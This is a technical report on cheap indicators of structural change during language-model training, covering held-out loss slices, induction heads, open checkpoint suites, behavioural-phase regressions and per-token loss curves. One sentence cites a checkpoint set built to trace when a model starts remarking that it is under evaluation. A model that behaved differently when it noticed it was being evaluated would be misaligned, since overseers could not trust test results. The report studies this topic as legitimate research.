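# Low-cost indicators of structural change during large language model training

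## What changes inside a model during training, and what can be measured

A large language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers start from random parameters and adjust them over weeks of training. The average prediction error, or loss, falls fairly smoothly during training, but the model's internal computation develops less evenly. Components form, sometimes within a short stretch of training, and some later fade or change function. A structural change is a change in this internal computation. An indicator is a number that developers compute repeatedly during training to show how the model is changing, and it is online if developers get its value early enough to affect decisions about the current run. Low-cost indicators include the loss on chosen kinds of text, short tests, simple classifiers applied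 to the model's internal state, scores for individual components, and estimates of how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters.

### Steps, tokens and loss

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text. An algorithm called the optimizer then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models designed for the study of training. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one step covers 2,097,152 tokens and the whole run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion.

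The error in question is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A fall of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the correct token has risen by about 10 per cent (as a geometric mean). Because each point on a loss curve averages over thousands of contexts, the curve can conceal a good deal. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example of parts of speech, grammatical constructions and word meanings: a model might learn them together or at quite different times, and the averaged curve would not tell an observer which.

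A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. Running a checkpoint on a text produces activations, the intermediate vectors that the model computes at every token position. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, a stack of layers adds to these vectors in turn. Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$; for each position $j$ up to $i$, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weights

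$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right),$$

with $d$ the length of the vectors, set how much of each $v_j$ the head adds at position $i$. "The head attends to position $j$" means that $a_{ij}$ is large. Between the attention layers sit multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately.

### The stages of a run

Developers now change the data several times during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a typical sequence for models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Most of the training is pretraining on web pages, academic papers and code. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, this stage used 5.93 trillion tokens for the model with 7 billion parameters (7B) and 5.50 trillion for the 32B model. Next comes mid-training on 100 billion tokens with a much higher share of mathematics, code and question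 answering, followed by a stage on long documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Anyone reading a logged curve needs to know where these boundaries lie. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks scores on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The score of OLMo 2 1B (an earlier Ai2 model) rose from 0.06 at step 20,000 of pretraining to 1.59 at the end, step 1,907,359, then reached 6.39 after mid-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that a mid-training run on Ai2's published configuration takes 23,852 steps, so the score quadrupled in about 1 per cent as many steps as pretraining took. Ai2 caused this jump by changing the training data. The number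 of tokens per step can also change between stages, so tokens make a safer horizontal axis than steps. Olmo 3 7B used batches of about 4 million tokens in pretraining, but the mid-training checkpoints that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) samples run to step 47,600, which for 100 billion tokens works out at about 2.1 million tokens per step.

### A reference case: induction heads

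An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Take a sequence of four random tokens and its repetition:

*kettle orbit mint seven kettle orbit mint seven*

Nothing in ordinary English makes "orbit" likely after "kettle", so the model has no basis for predicting it in the first half of the sequence. At position 5, where "kettle" appears for the second time, two attention heads in different layers can together predict "orbit".

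1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity across. The vector at position 2 now encodes both "this token is *orbit*" and "the token before it is *kettle*".
2. In the later layer, the induction head at position 5 computes its query from "kettle". The key at position 2 includes "preceded by *kettle*", so query and key match and most of the attention weight lands there.
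3. The value at position 2 carries "orbit". Adding it at position 5 raises the model's score for "orbit" as the next token.

At position 6, the same operation leads from "orbit" to position 3 and promotes "mint". The rule works for any tokens, so random ones make a good test. No memorized phrase could help a model predict the second half of a random sequence, so a model that predicts it well must be copying from the context.

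The mechanism needs two layers because, in the first layer, the key at position 2 depends only on "orbit", not on "kettle". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by changing the architecture so that each key was a trainable mixture of the current position's key and the preceding one's. This lets a key include information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never showed the effect, developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

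The same work, from the AI company Anthropic, made induction heads the standard example of an abrupt structural change. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which indicates how much context improves the model's predictions. In models with more than one layer, the gap was under 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the correct token received about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it received at position 50. Over the same interval, heads began to score highly on prefix matching, the tendency to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The training loss also fell faster for a short period,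 producing a small bump in the curve that was absent in one-layer models. The interval did not coincide with any scheduled change to the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's adjustments), and the pattern recurred when the team trained some small models on a different dataset.

The change is clearest on single tokens. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. The loss on "leys", the last of four tokens in "The Dursleys", fell sharply because the name had already appeared. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", and the model now predicted it again.

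"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports stronger causal evidence for small models than for large ones. In small models, removing individual heads eliminated much of the benefit from context, and nearly all of it in models without MLPs. The paper reports no such experiments on its full-scale models and uses only 15 snapshots of each, too few to show that two curves turned at the same moment. It also suggests that the changes may have a common cause, in which the models learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general and induction heads were one of several results.

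### Structure, behaviour and metric

Three things can change in a case like this. The structure is the computation, here the pair of cooperating heads. Behaviour is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to continuations, such as the higher probability of "orbit" at position 5. A metric is a number that someone has chosen to compute from either, and it is the only one of the three that a log records directly. All three changed together during the 2022 bump, which makes it a convenient but slightly misleading textbook case.

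A metric can stay constant while a model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-way question a probability of 0.10, and some thousands of steps later 0.24, while a wrong option stays at 0.30. Accuracy is zero both times, but the loss on the correct answer falls from 3.3 bits to 2.1. Ettinger and colleagues found that their small trial models scored at chance on many mathematics, code and multiple-choice benchmarks. For these models they therefore measured bits per byte, the loss on a reference answer in bits divided by the answer's length in bytes, which changes before accuracy does. When accuracy later starts to rise, the jump in the curve may reflect the scoring rule more than any sudden change in the model.

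A model's internal structure can also change while a metric stays constant. The gap of 0.4 nats held for the rest of training, but Olsson and colleagues caution that the mechanisms producing it may have changed. Predictions at the 50th token kept improving, and taking another 0.4 nats off a lower loss is presumably harder, so later mechanisms may have contributed. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found this kind of turnover in three models with about a billion active parameters, where induction heads also form early. Of the heads that passed an induction test either when the circuit first formed or at the final checkpoint, only 29 to 33 per cent passed at both. That figure probably exaggerates the turnover, because some heads that no longer passed the test still mattered to the copying when Xu removed them. Other early induction heads had dropped out of the circuit and become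 attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token whatever the content.

A change inside a model can coincide with a change in its behaviour without fully explaining it. Trott describes a study of how small Pythia models come to separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two attention heads in one layer began to attend to the disambiguating word just as the model's representations began to separate the senses. Disabling the heads reduced performance without abolishing it, and the effect was weaker in larger models, where several heads had overlapping functions. Other changes have so far been described only through behaviour, which shows when they occurred but not where in the network. Biderman and colleagues report that after step 65,000, nearly halfway through training, Pythia models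 of 2.8B parameters and above began to show a correlation between accuracy on a task and the frequency of its terms in the training data.

### What measurement during the run adds

After a training run ends, researchers can examine only the checkpoints that someone saved. The published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B are 10,000 steps apart early in training, or about 21 billion tokens, which is several times the width of the 2022 induction window. Ai2 later released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a second run from the same starting parameters with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. Ai2 warns in the documentation that the new checkpoints are not identical to those of the original run, because large-scale training is not deterministic. Users can compare the two runs at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, but they cannot recover what happened between those steps in the original. For post-training,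 cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* similarly repeats the first 100 steps of fine-tuning for Olmo 3 32B, with a checkpoint every 25 steps, to trace when the model starts to remark that it is under evaluation.

An online indicator can let developers save those checkpoints during the original run. When the indicator's trend changes, they can save more often, run a fuller set of tests on the current model, or pause training until somebody has examined it. The extra checkpoints should include the optimizer's internal state as well as the parameters, since both are needed to resume training faithfully. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* could resume OLMo 2 1B from the end of pretraining because Ai2 had published the optimizer state.

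There is little time to compute an indicator while a sudden change is happening. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 44.5 days, including interruptions. Over 656,000 steps, that is roughly six seconds per step. An event spanning 2.5 billion tokens, like the one in 2022, would last about 300 steps at this batch size, or half an hour. An indicator that takes a day to compute would lag some 15,000 steps behind the model, so it could track slow trends but would come too late to help decide what to save.

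### Open checkpoint suites

Indicators have to be tested on training runs, and most of the public evidence comes from open checkpoint suites, which are released models or model families with many intermediate checkpoints. Pythia still has the most closely spaced checkpoints at the very start of training. Its models saw the same data in the same order, and Biderman and colleagues provide a tool to recover the exact contents of every batch. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest sizes with nine new random seeds each, varying both the initial parameters and the composition of batches.

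Several studies that used the larger suites report which checkpoints exist. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) gives the number of checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) identifies the earliest one for OLMo 2 7B. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the spacing between checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B and for Apertus 8B, another fully open model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists revisions of Olmo 3 32B, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses Amber and Crystal, two 7B models from the LLM360 project that differ mainly in how much code they were trained on. A dash in the table marks a value to look up in the model's repository, where the Hugging Face function `list_repo_refs` returns every saved revision.

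| Suite | Size | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints and spacing | Earliest after step 0 | Seeds per size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | 154: step 0, powers of two to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | step 1 (2.1M tokens) | 1 | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 300B | 154, spaced as in Pythia | step 1 (2.1M) | 10 | van der Wal and colleagues |
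| OLMo 1 (0724 version) | 1B | 3.05T | — | step 1,000 (2B) | 1 | Xu |
| OLMoE | 7B, of which 1B active per token | 5.12T | — | step 5,000 (20B) | 1 | Xu |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1B | 4T | 267 including mid-training; 10,000 steps (21B) apart early on | step 10,000 (21B) | 1 | *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*; Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 1B, early rerun | 1B | about 78B | every 1,000 steps (2.1B) | step 1,000 (2.1B) | 1 | Ai2 |
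| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | about 4T | — | 1B tokens | 1 | *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7B | 5.93T | about every 4B tokens | 4.2B tokens | 1 | Ai2; *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | 5.50T | — | step 1,000 (8.4B) | 1 | Ai2; *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* |
| Apertus 8B | 8B | 15T | about every 210B tokens | 210B tokens | 1 | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
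| LLM360 Amber | 7B | — | about 20 sampled within the first 1T tokens | — | — | *What do Language Models Learn and When?* |

Despite their number, releases from 2026 add limited data on how models change during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) publishes checkpoints from controlled runs of a 31M-parameter model, which are useful for testing one factor at a time. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) covers a family of models that grows from 2B to 120B parameters, with each larger model starting from the trained weights of a smaller one. It lists only the final public checkpoint for each stage, so readers can compare the stages but can't trace the changes between them.

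The questions a suite can answer depend on its early checkpoints. If induction heads formed at the token counts reported in 2022, their formation in Olmo 3 32B would fall entirely between step 0 and the first trained checkpoint. Olmo 3 7B and Pythia would each have one checkpoint during formation, but Pythia, whose checkpoint is at step 2,000, would also have eleven trained checkpoints before formation began. Apertus's first trained checkpoint would come too late by a factor of forty.

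Training runs repeated with different random seeds are even scarcer. The largest models in PolyPythias have 410M parameters. Among the alternatives that van der Wal and colleagues review, ten GPT-2 runs at 124M and 355M have 600 checkpoints each, but the checkpoints from ten 7B runs with different seeds are not public. Repeated runs are needed because a false-alarm rate, the share of runs in which the alarm sounds but the event never occurs, is meaningless for a single run. In PolyPythias, only two runs, both at 410M, stood out from others of their size in final accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. With one seed per size, a developer could not have told such a run from a normal one.

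## Loss on held-out slices of text

The spikes that marked out two PolyPythias runs were large enough to see in the total training loss. A change that affects only one kind of token usually isn't. To catch such changes, developers measure the loss separately on held-out slices, fixed sets of text or tokens of one kind that they keep out of training. If slice $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of the evaluation tokens and has loss $L_s$, the total is

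$$L = \sum_s w_s L_s .$$

If a model learns to close brackets in code, and its loss on closing brackets falls by 1 nat, the total loss falls by only 0.005 nats when those brackets are 0.5 per cent of the tokens. Ordinary progress regularly lowers the total loss by that much. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, fitted loss curves for several models, including the original OLMo 7B. By their fit, OLMo's loss near the end of training was about 2.04 nats and proportional to the step count to the power −0.053, so 5 per cent more steps lowered it by about 0.005 nats.

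Changes in opposite directions also disappear in an average. Mircea and colleagues trained models of 14M to 472M parameters and compared the loss $\ell_i$ on each token at one step with its loss at twice that step. They computed the average size of the change, $M$, and the share of it that cancels, $D$:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta \ell_i|, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta \ell_i|}, \qquad |\Delta L| = M(1-D).$$

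Early in training, the total loss curve flattened abruptly. As it did, $M$, the average size of the change in a token's loss, fell only from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, but $D$, the fraction of that change that cancelled across tokens, rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The improvement in total loss therefore shrank from 0.375 to 0.025 nats. Both $M$ and $D$ are easy to log, since they need only the per-token losses from two checkpoints. A high $D$ is harder to interpret, because losses that merely fluctuate also cancel. Mircea and colleagues found less cancellation over longer intervals, so some of it was probably fluctuation.

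### Building the slices

The simplest procedure is to collect held-out text from several sources, run the model over it at each measurement, and save the loss on every token. If each token is labeled by domain, language, type, position and frequency, one pass over the text gives the loss on every slice. Storing the losses for a million tokens takes 2 megabytes at two bytes each.

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, treated each word as its own slice. They took 611 words from a checklist for studying young children's vocabulary, found up to 512 held-out occurrences of each, and measured the average loss on each word at about 200 points during the training of four models. They counted a word as acquired at the step where a curve fitted to its loss passed halfway between chance and the model's best value. Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent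 of the variation in acquisition time (on a logarithmic scale), against 1 per cent in children. Slices that differ in word frequency will therefore tend to improve at different times for that reason alone, so anyone comparing nouns with verbs, for example, should match them for frequency first.

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on 300 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English text and estimated when the loss on each validation token fell most steeply.

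| Slice | How to label the tokens | Order in which losses fell |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Source of the document | Books, papers and general web text first; mathematics and factual knowledge next; reasoning, question answering and code last (Wang and colleagues) |
| Language | Language of the document | English slightly before Chinese (Wang and colleagues) |
| Token type | Part-of-speech tagger, or rules for digits, brackets and word endings | Verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words, in left-to-right models and after allowing for frequency (Chang and Bergen) |
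| Frequency | Count in the training corpus, grouped into bins | Frequent tokens before rare ones (both) |
| Context needed | Shortest context that gives 90 per cent of full-context performance | Short contexts first, those over 256 tokens last (Wang and colleagues) |

Some slices need to be divided further because their parts can change in opposite directions. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 small GPT-2 models and tested whether they preferred the correct verb form in sentences with singular and plural subjects. The models initially preferred plural forms. Accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply at the start and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs dropped and then rose. In an average over both kinds of sentence, much of this change would cancel out. The study measured accuracy, but the same problem applies to loss.

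A slice also has to be large enough that sampling noise doesn't hide the change in loss. If the change in loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across tokens, the average over $n$ independent tokens has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 nats, 2,500 tokens give a standard error of 0.01 nats. The true error is probably larger, partly because tokens from the same document aren't independent, so resampling whole documents gives a safer estimate. The text must stay the same throughout the run, because new text at each measurement would add noise from differences in difficulty between samples.

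### Bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. A tokenizer with longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, each of them harder. Bits per byte removes most of this dependence by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, $B$:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{B \ln 2} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

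Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. Its score is 2.0 / 0.693 / 4.5 = 0.64 bits per byte. Another model has a loss of 1.7 nats per token, but its tokens average 3.6 bytes, so its score is 0.68. The first model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

Within a single run, $N/B$ is constant for each slice, so the conversion rescales a curve without changing its shape. The conversion matters when developers compare a run with an earlier one that used a different tokenizer. For a slice of particular words, they should define the slice by its characters and add up the loss on all the tokens that cover them, because another tokenizer may split the words differently. Scores in bits per byte aren't comparable across languages. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so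 equal uncertainty per character gives very different scores.

### The in-context learning score

Slices by position in the context show how much a model gains from the text it has already read. The in-context learning score is the loss late in the context minus the loss early in it. Olsson and colleagues used the 500th and 50th tokens:

$$\text{ICL} = \bar{L}_{500} - \bar{L}_{50},$$

where each term is an average over many texts. A more negative score means that more context helps more, so the change of 2022 appears as a drop to about −0.4 nats.

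A sudden drop in the score shows that predictions late in the text have improved relative to predictions near its start. It doesn't identify the mechanism, since a model could also improve by keeping track of the topic or the author's style. The score can drop even if late predictions haven't improved. If the loss at token 50 rises by 0.1 nats while the loss at token 500 stays the same, the score drops by 0.1, so it's worth logging both losses as well as their difference.

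Developers can make the score easier to interpret by controlling for differences in the text. Web pages often open with titles and menus, so the 50th and 500th tokens are different kinds of text. Scoring the same target tokens twice, once with 500 tokens of context and once with only the last 50, removes this difference, but it requires extra passes through the model. Developers can also log the loss on the second half of repeated random sequences, which is much more specific to copying than the score.

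The score is less useful after the early drop. It stayed flat in the 2022 models, yet in the 1.5B model of Wang and colleagues, tokens that need long contexts were among the last to improve. The two results are compatible because the score stays constant whenever the losses at both positions fall by the same amount. Loss on tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context is probably a better way to track long-range prediction late in a run.

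### Behavioural phases

A falling loss leaves open what a model bases its predictions on. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the probabilities that models gave to words with three simple statistics. The first was unigram probability, a word's overall frequency in a corpus. The 5-gram probability measures how often the word follows the four words before it. (When the full sequence was missing from the corpus, they used a shorter one and multiplied by 0.4 for each word dropped.) Semantic similarity was the cosine between a fixed vector for the word and the average vector of the words in its context. At every checkpoint they fitted the regression

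$$z(\ln p_{\text{model}}) = \beta_1\, z(\ln p_{\text{1-gram}}) + \beta_5\, z(\ln p_{\text{5-gram}}) + \beta_s\, z(\text{similarity}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $z$ rescales each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each coefficient estimates how strongly the model's probabilities follow one statistic when the other two stay fixed. This matters because the three overlap. With one of the two sets of word vectors, similarity had a correlation of almost 0.7 with unigram log-probability.

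The test words came from web sentences, one word per sentence, with at least four words before it. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the regressions on 77,999 of them and checked the fit on another 39,474. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models:

- The Pythia and PolyPythias models, all trained on a corpus called the Pile.
- GPT-2 models of 117M and 345M parameters, with four seeds each, trained on the smaller OpenWebText corpus.
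- Eighteen new models of 130M to 169M parameters, which they trained on OpenWebText for 4,000 steps. These comprised six transformers, six Mamba models (a state-space architecture) and six RWKV models (a recurrent one). Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order.

All the models went through three phases. In phase 1, as the models learned which words are common, the unigram coefficient rose sharply from about zero to a peak. The similarity coefficient rose with it, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. In phase 2, the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient climbed steeply. In phase 3, the coefficients began to settle. Chang and Bergen described the start of this sequence in 2021, when they found that models moved from unigram towards bigram (two-word) predictions.

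At the unigram peak, the three statistics explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but it was never below half after the first 32 steps (64 in the 31M Pythia model and 128 in the 14M one). By the time the share had fallen, the largest Pythia models were outperforming smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so their predictions probably reflected more complex cues that the regression omits.

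The order of the phases was much more stable than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, but in the GPT-2 pair the larger model was later. Models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases after fewer steps than Pythia models. Each of their steps also covered about 0.5 million tokens instead of 2 million, so they had seen less than a quarter as many tokens. A developer therefore can't use the step or token count of a phase boundary in one run to locate it in another. The study doesn't show why the timing differed between the two groups, since they had different corpora, batch sizes and run lengths. The boundaries are also approximate, because most of the Pythia checkpoints used are spaced by factors of two.

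The coefficients also moved less in smaller models, which kept a larger unigram coefficient and gained a smaller 5-gram coefficient, perhaps because they had too little capacity to replace the simpler statistics.

When this regression is used during training, the n-gram counts and similarities are computed only once, and each measurement then takes a pass over short sentences. Every healthy model tested followed the same sequence, so a run that departs from it deserves attention. One checkpoint of a 345M GPT-2 model, at step 256,000, differed from the other seeds in this way. The regression is less suited to detecting a new capability late in training, when the coefficients have settled and much of what is still changing doesn't affect them. It also measures only resemblance, and a model can agree with 5-gram statistics without storing anything like a table of five-word sequences.

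### Loss on single tokens

Wang and colleagues took slicing to its limit and followed the loss on each individual token in its context. They approximated each curve with a sigmoid, a smooth step between two levels:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i (t-\tau_i)}}\right].$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the learning time (the centre of the step), $\Delta_i$ is the step's height and $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness. The middle 80 per cent of the drop takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$. If the steps have similar shapes, how fast the total loss falls at any moment depends mostly on how many tokens have learning times near that moment. Wang and colleagues found many early learning times and progressively fewer later ones. The sum of the steps was smooth and close to the measured total loss. The pattern held across more than 110 runs with different amounts of data and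 model sizes of up to 6B parameters.

Their clearest demonstration uses synthetic data. They trained an 8-layer transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, in equal numbers, and measured the loss only on the answer. The average loss fell in nearly a straight line, so it did not show the abrupt drops in loss on individual answers. The loss on each answer stayed close to the level of guessing, fell over a short interval, and then levelled off near zero. Short expressions improved first and long ones last.

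The evidence from natural text is weaker because real token losses are noisy and a sigmoid with an adjustable width can also fit a fairly gradual decline. Fitting every token with the same family of curves also makes the steps look more alike. Researchers who claim abruptness should fit a gradual curve to the same tokens and check which curve better predicts checkpoints left out of the fit. The learning times are still useful. Wang and colleagues took a 290M model at step 2,000 and gave more weight to training samples whose tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800 in a reference run. Validation loss then fell 11 per cent faster than with the original data.

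Estimating $\tau_i$ requires the loss level reached after the step, and Chang and Bergen's acquisition time requires the best value of the whole run, so neither can be computed in real time. Developers can instead use learning times from an earlier run to choose the slices, then track the loss on those slices in the current run.

### Loss by direction in parameter space

Even the loss on one token can combine several changes. The answer to an addition problem may depend both on adding two digits and on carrying a 1, which a model might learn at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divided the loss by direction in parameter space as well as by token. Their method, POLCA, works as follows:

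1. At intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, and add it to a set of mutually perpendicular directions.
2. For each token $x$, direction $b$ and pair of successive checkpoints, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along $b$. To first order this is $\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$, the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance moved along $b$. The full method adds a correction for curvature.
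3. Add up these contributions over time, which gives one curve per token and direction, and group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9M-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions, but at most 51 per cent of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, one group reached 97 per cent. After step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off, 35.5 per cent of the POLCA groups had breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. Random directions still produced a group with 90 per cent carries, but only 3.1 per cent of their groups had late breakthroughs, so the choice of direction matters mainly for finding late changes.

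In a 40M model trained on Wikipedia, some groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists. The ordinary loss curves for the same tokens were smooth.

This work defines a breakthrough loosely, as the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, even if nothing abrupt happens there. A late breakthrough therefore means that the greatest acceleration came late on average, which is a weaker claim than a sudden change. The low figure for random directions supports this weaker claim. The labels for the Wikipedia groups were also refined by hand.

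Kangaslahti and colleagues saw no late steps when they grouped ordinary token losses from the Wikipedia model, whereas Wang and colleagues report steps throughout training. The method may explain the difference, since averaging over a group of tokens can smooth out steps that are visible in the losses of individual tokens. The training runs also differed greatly in length, at about 115 million tokens against 300 billion. POLCA remains a research tool for large runs because it needs closely spaced checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, and it builds its set of directions from the whole run. Per-token losses take far less compute and show changes in what the model predicts.

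### False steps and false smoothness

If the training data contain the test text, a problem called contamination, the loss can drop without the model having developed a new mechanism. The loss on that text falls soon after the model trains on it, while the loss on comparable new text does not. Michaelov and colleagues guarded against this by discarding every sentence that occurred in either training corpus, then searching again after cutting each sentence off at the test word. An exact search misses paraphrases and near-copies, so a second slice of text written after the training data were collected is a useful control. For Pythia, researchers can also use the batch-recovery tool to check directly what the model trained on just before a drop.

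Choosing slices after the run makes it easy to mistake chance for a real change, and saving every token's loss makes this problem worse. If a test for jumps gives a false positive on 1 per cent of flat curves, searching 1,000 slices with flat curves will produce about ten false jumps. A false jump typically appears in an oddly narrow slice, with no change in closely related slices. Developers should fix their main slices before the run. They can still explore if they find a slice using half of the documents and test it on the other half. A run with another seed is a stronger test, because both halves share the chance effects of a single run. Real effects can pass this test. The order in which Evanson and colleagues' 48 models acquired their skills had an average correlation of 0.74 between models.

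A change in the learning rate tends to shift the loss on many unrelated slices at the same step. In a likely example from Mircea and colleagues, the loss curve of OLMo 7B flattened at about step 4,600, compared with 3,700 for OLMo 1B, although their larger models otherwise tended to flatten earlier. They attribute the delay to OLMo 7B's longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, which lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. Plotting the learning rate below the slice losses shows when they change together. To test whether a scheduled change in the learning rate caused a drop in loss, developers can return to a checkpoint just before the change and train a short branch without it. If the loss still drops, the schedule didn't cause it.

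A new data mix changes the loss on the slices most similar to the added text, starting at the boundary between stages, as with the how-to scores of OLMo 2 1B. A branch that continues on the old mix can test whether the new mix caused the change. If the learning rate changes at the same boundary, separating the two causes requires branches that change only one of them. Training loss is a poor guide at such points because the text it averages over has changed, while the text in held-out slices stays the same. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their data, the training loss fell faster but towards a higher limit.

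The loss on a slice can fall smoothly even when some tokens change abruptly. A fall of 0.05 nats between two checkpoints could mean that every token improved by 0.05 nats, or that 5 per cent of them improved by a full nat and the rest did not change. A histogram of per-token changes distinguishes these cases. If a small group of tokens accounts for most of the fall, the next step is to check whether they changed together or one after another, which requires checkpoints spaced at intervals shorter than the change itself.

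## Small behavioural tests on intermediate models

A lower loss on a slice of text means that a model predicts that text better, but it doesn't show whether the model can answer a question or do a task. To test this, developers use behavioural snapshots, which are small fixed sets of test items that they give the model at intervals during training. Most published tests suit finished models. A half-trained model tends to ignore instructions and keep writing after the answer, so its score can stay at chance for much of training. Developers therefore need items and scoring rules that detect progress before the model can answer correctly.

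### Choosing and scoring items

Minimal pairs work earliest. Each item has two continuations that differ in one respect, only one of which is correct. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, English requires "are" and rules out "is". The score is the margin between the two log-probabilities,

$$d = \ln p(\text{correct}\mid x) - \ln p(\text{wrong}\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the text before the choice. Accuracy is the share of items with $d>0$, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction or write anything.

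The wrong option must be wrong however the sentence continues. A competent model may give "book" a fairly high probability after "I love", because the sentence could continue as "I love book clubs". *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* solves this by adding a full stop to both options as a closing token, so that it compares "books." with "book." rather than "books" with "book". On items of this kind, Pythia's probabilities for the correct forms began to rise within about the first 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. Once the probabilities had settled, both Pythia and Olmo 3 7B gave the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one, a margin of about 3.5 nats.

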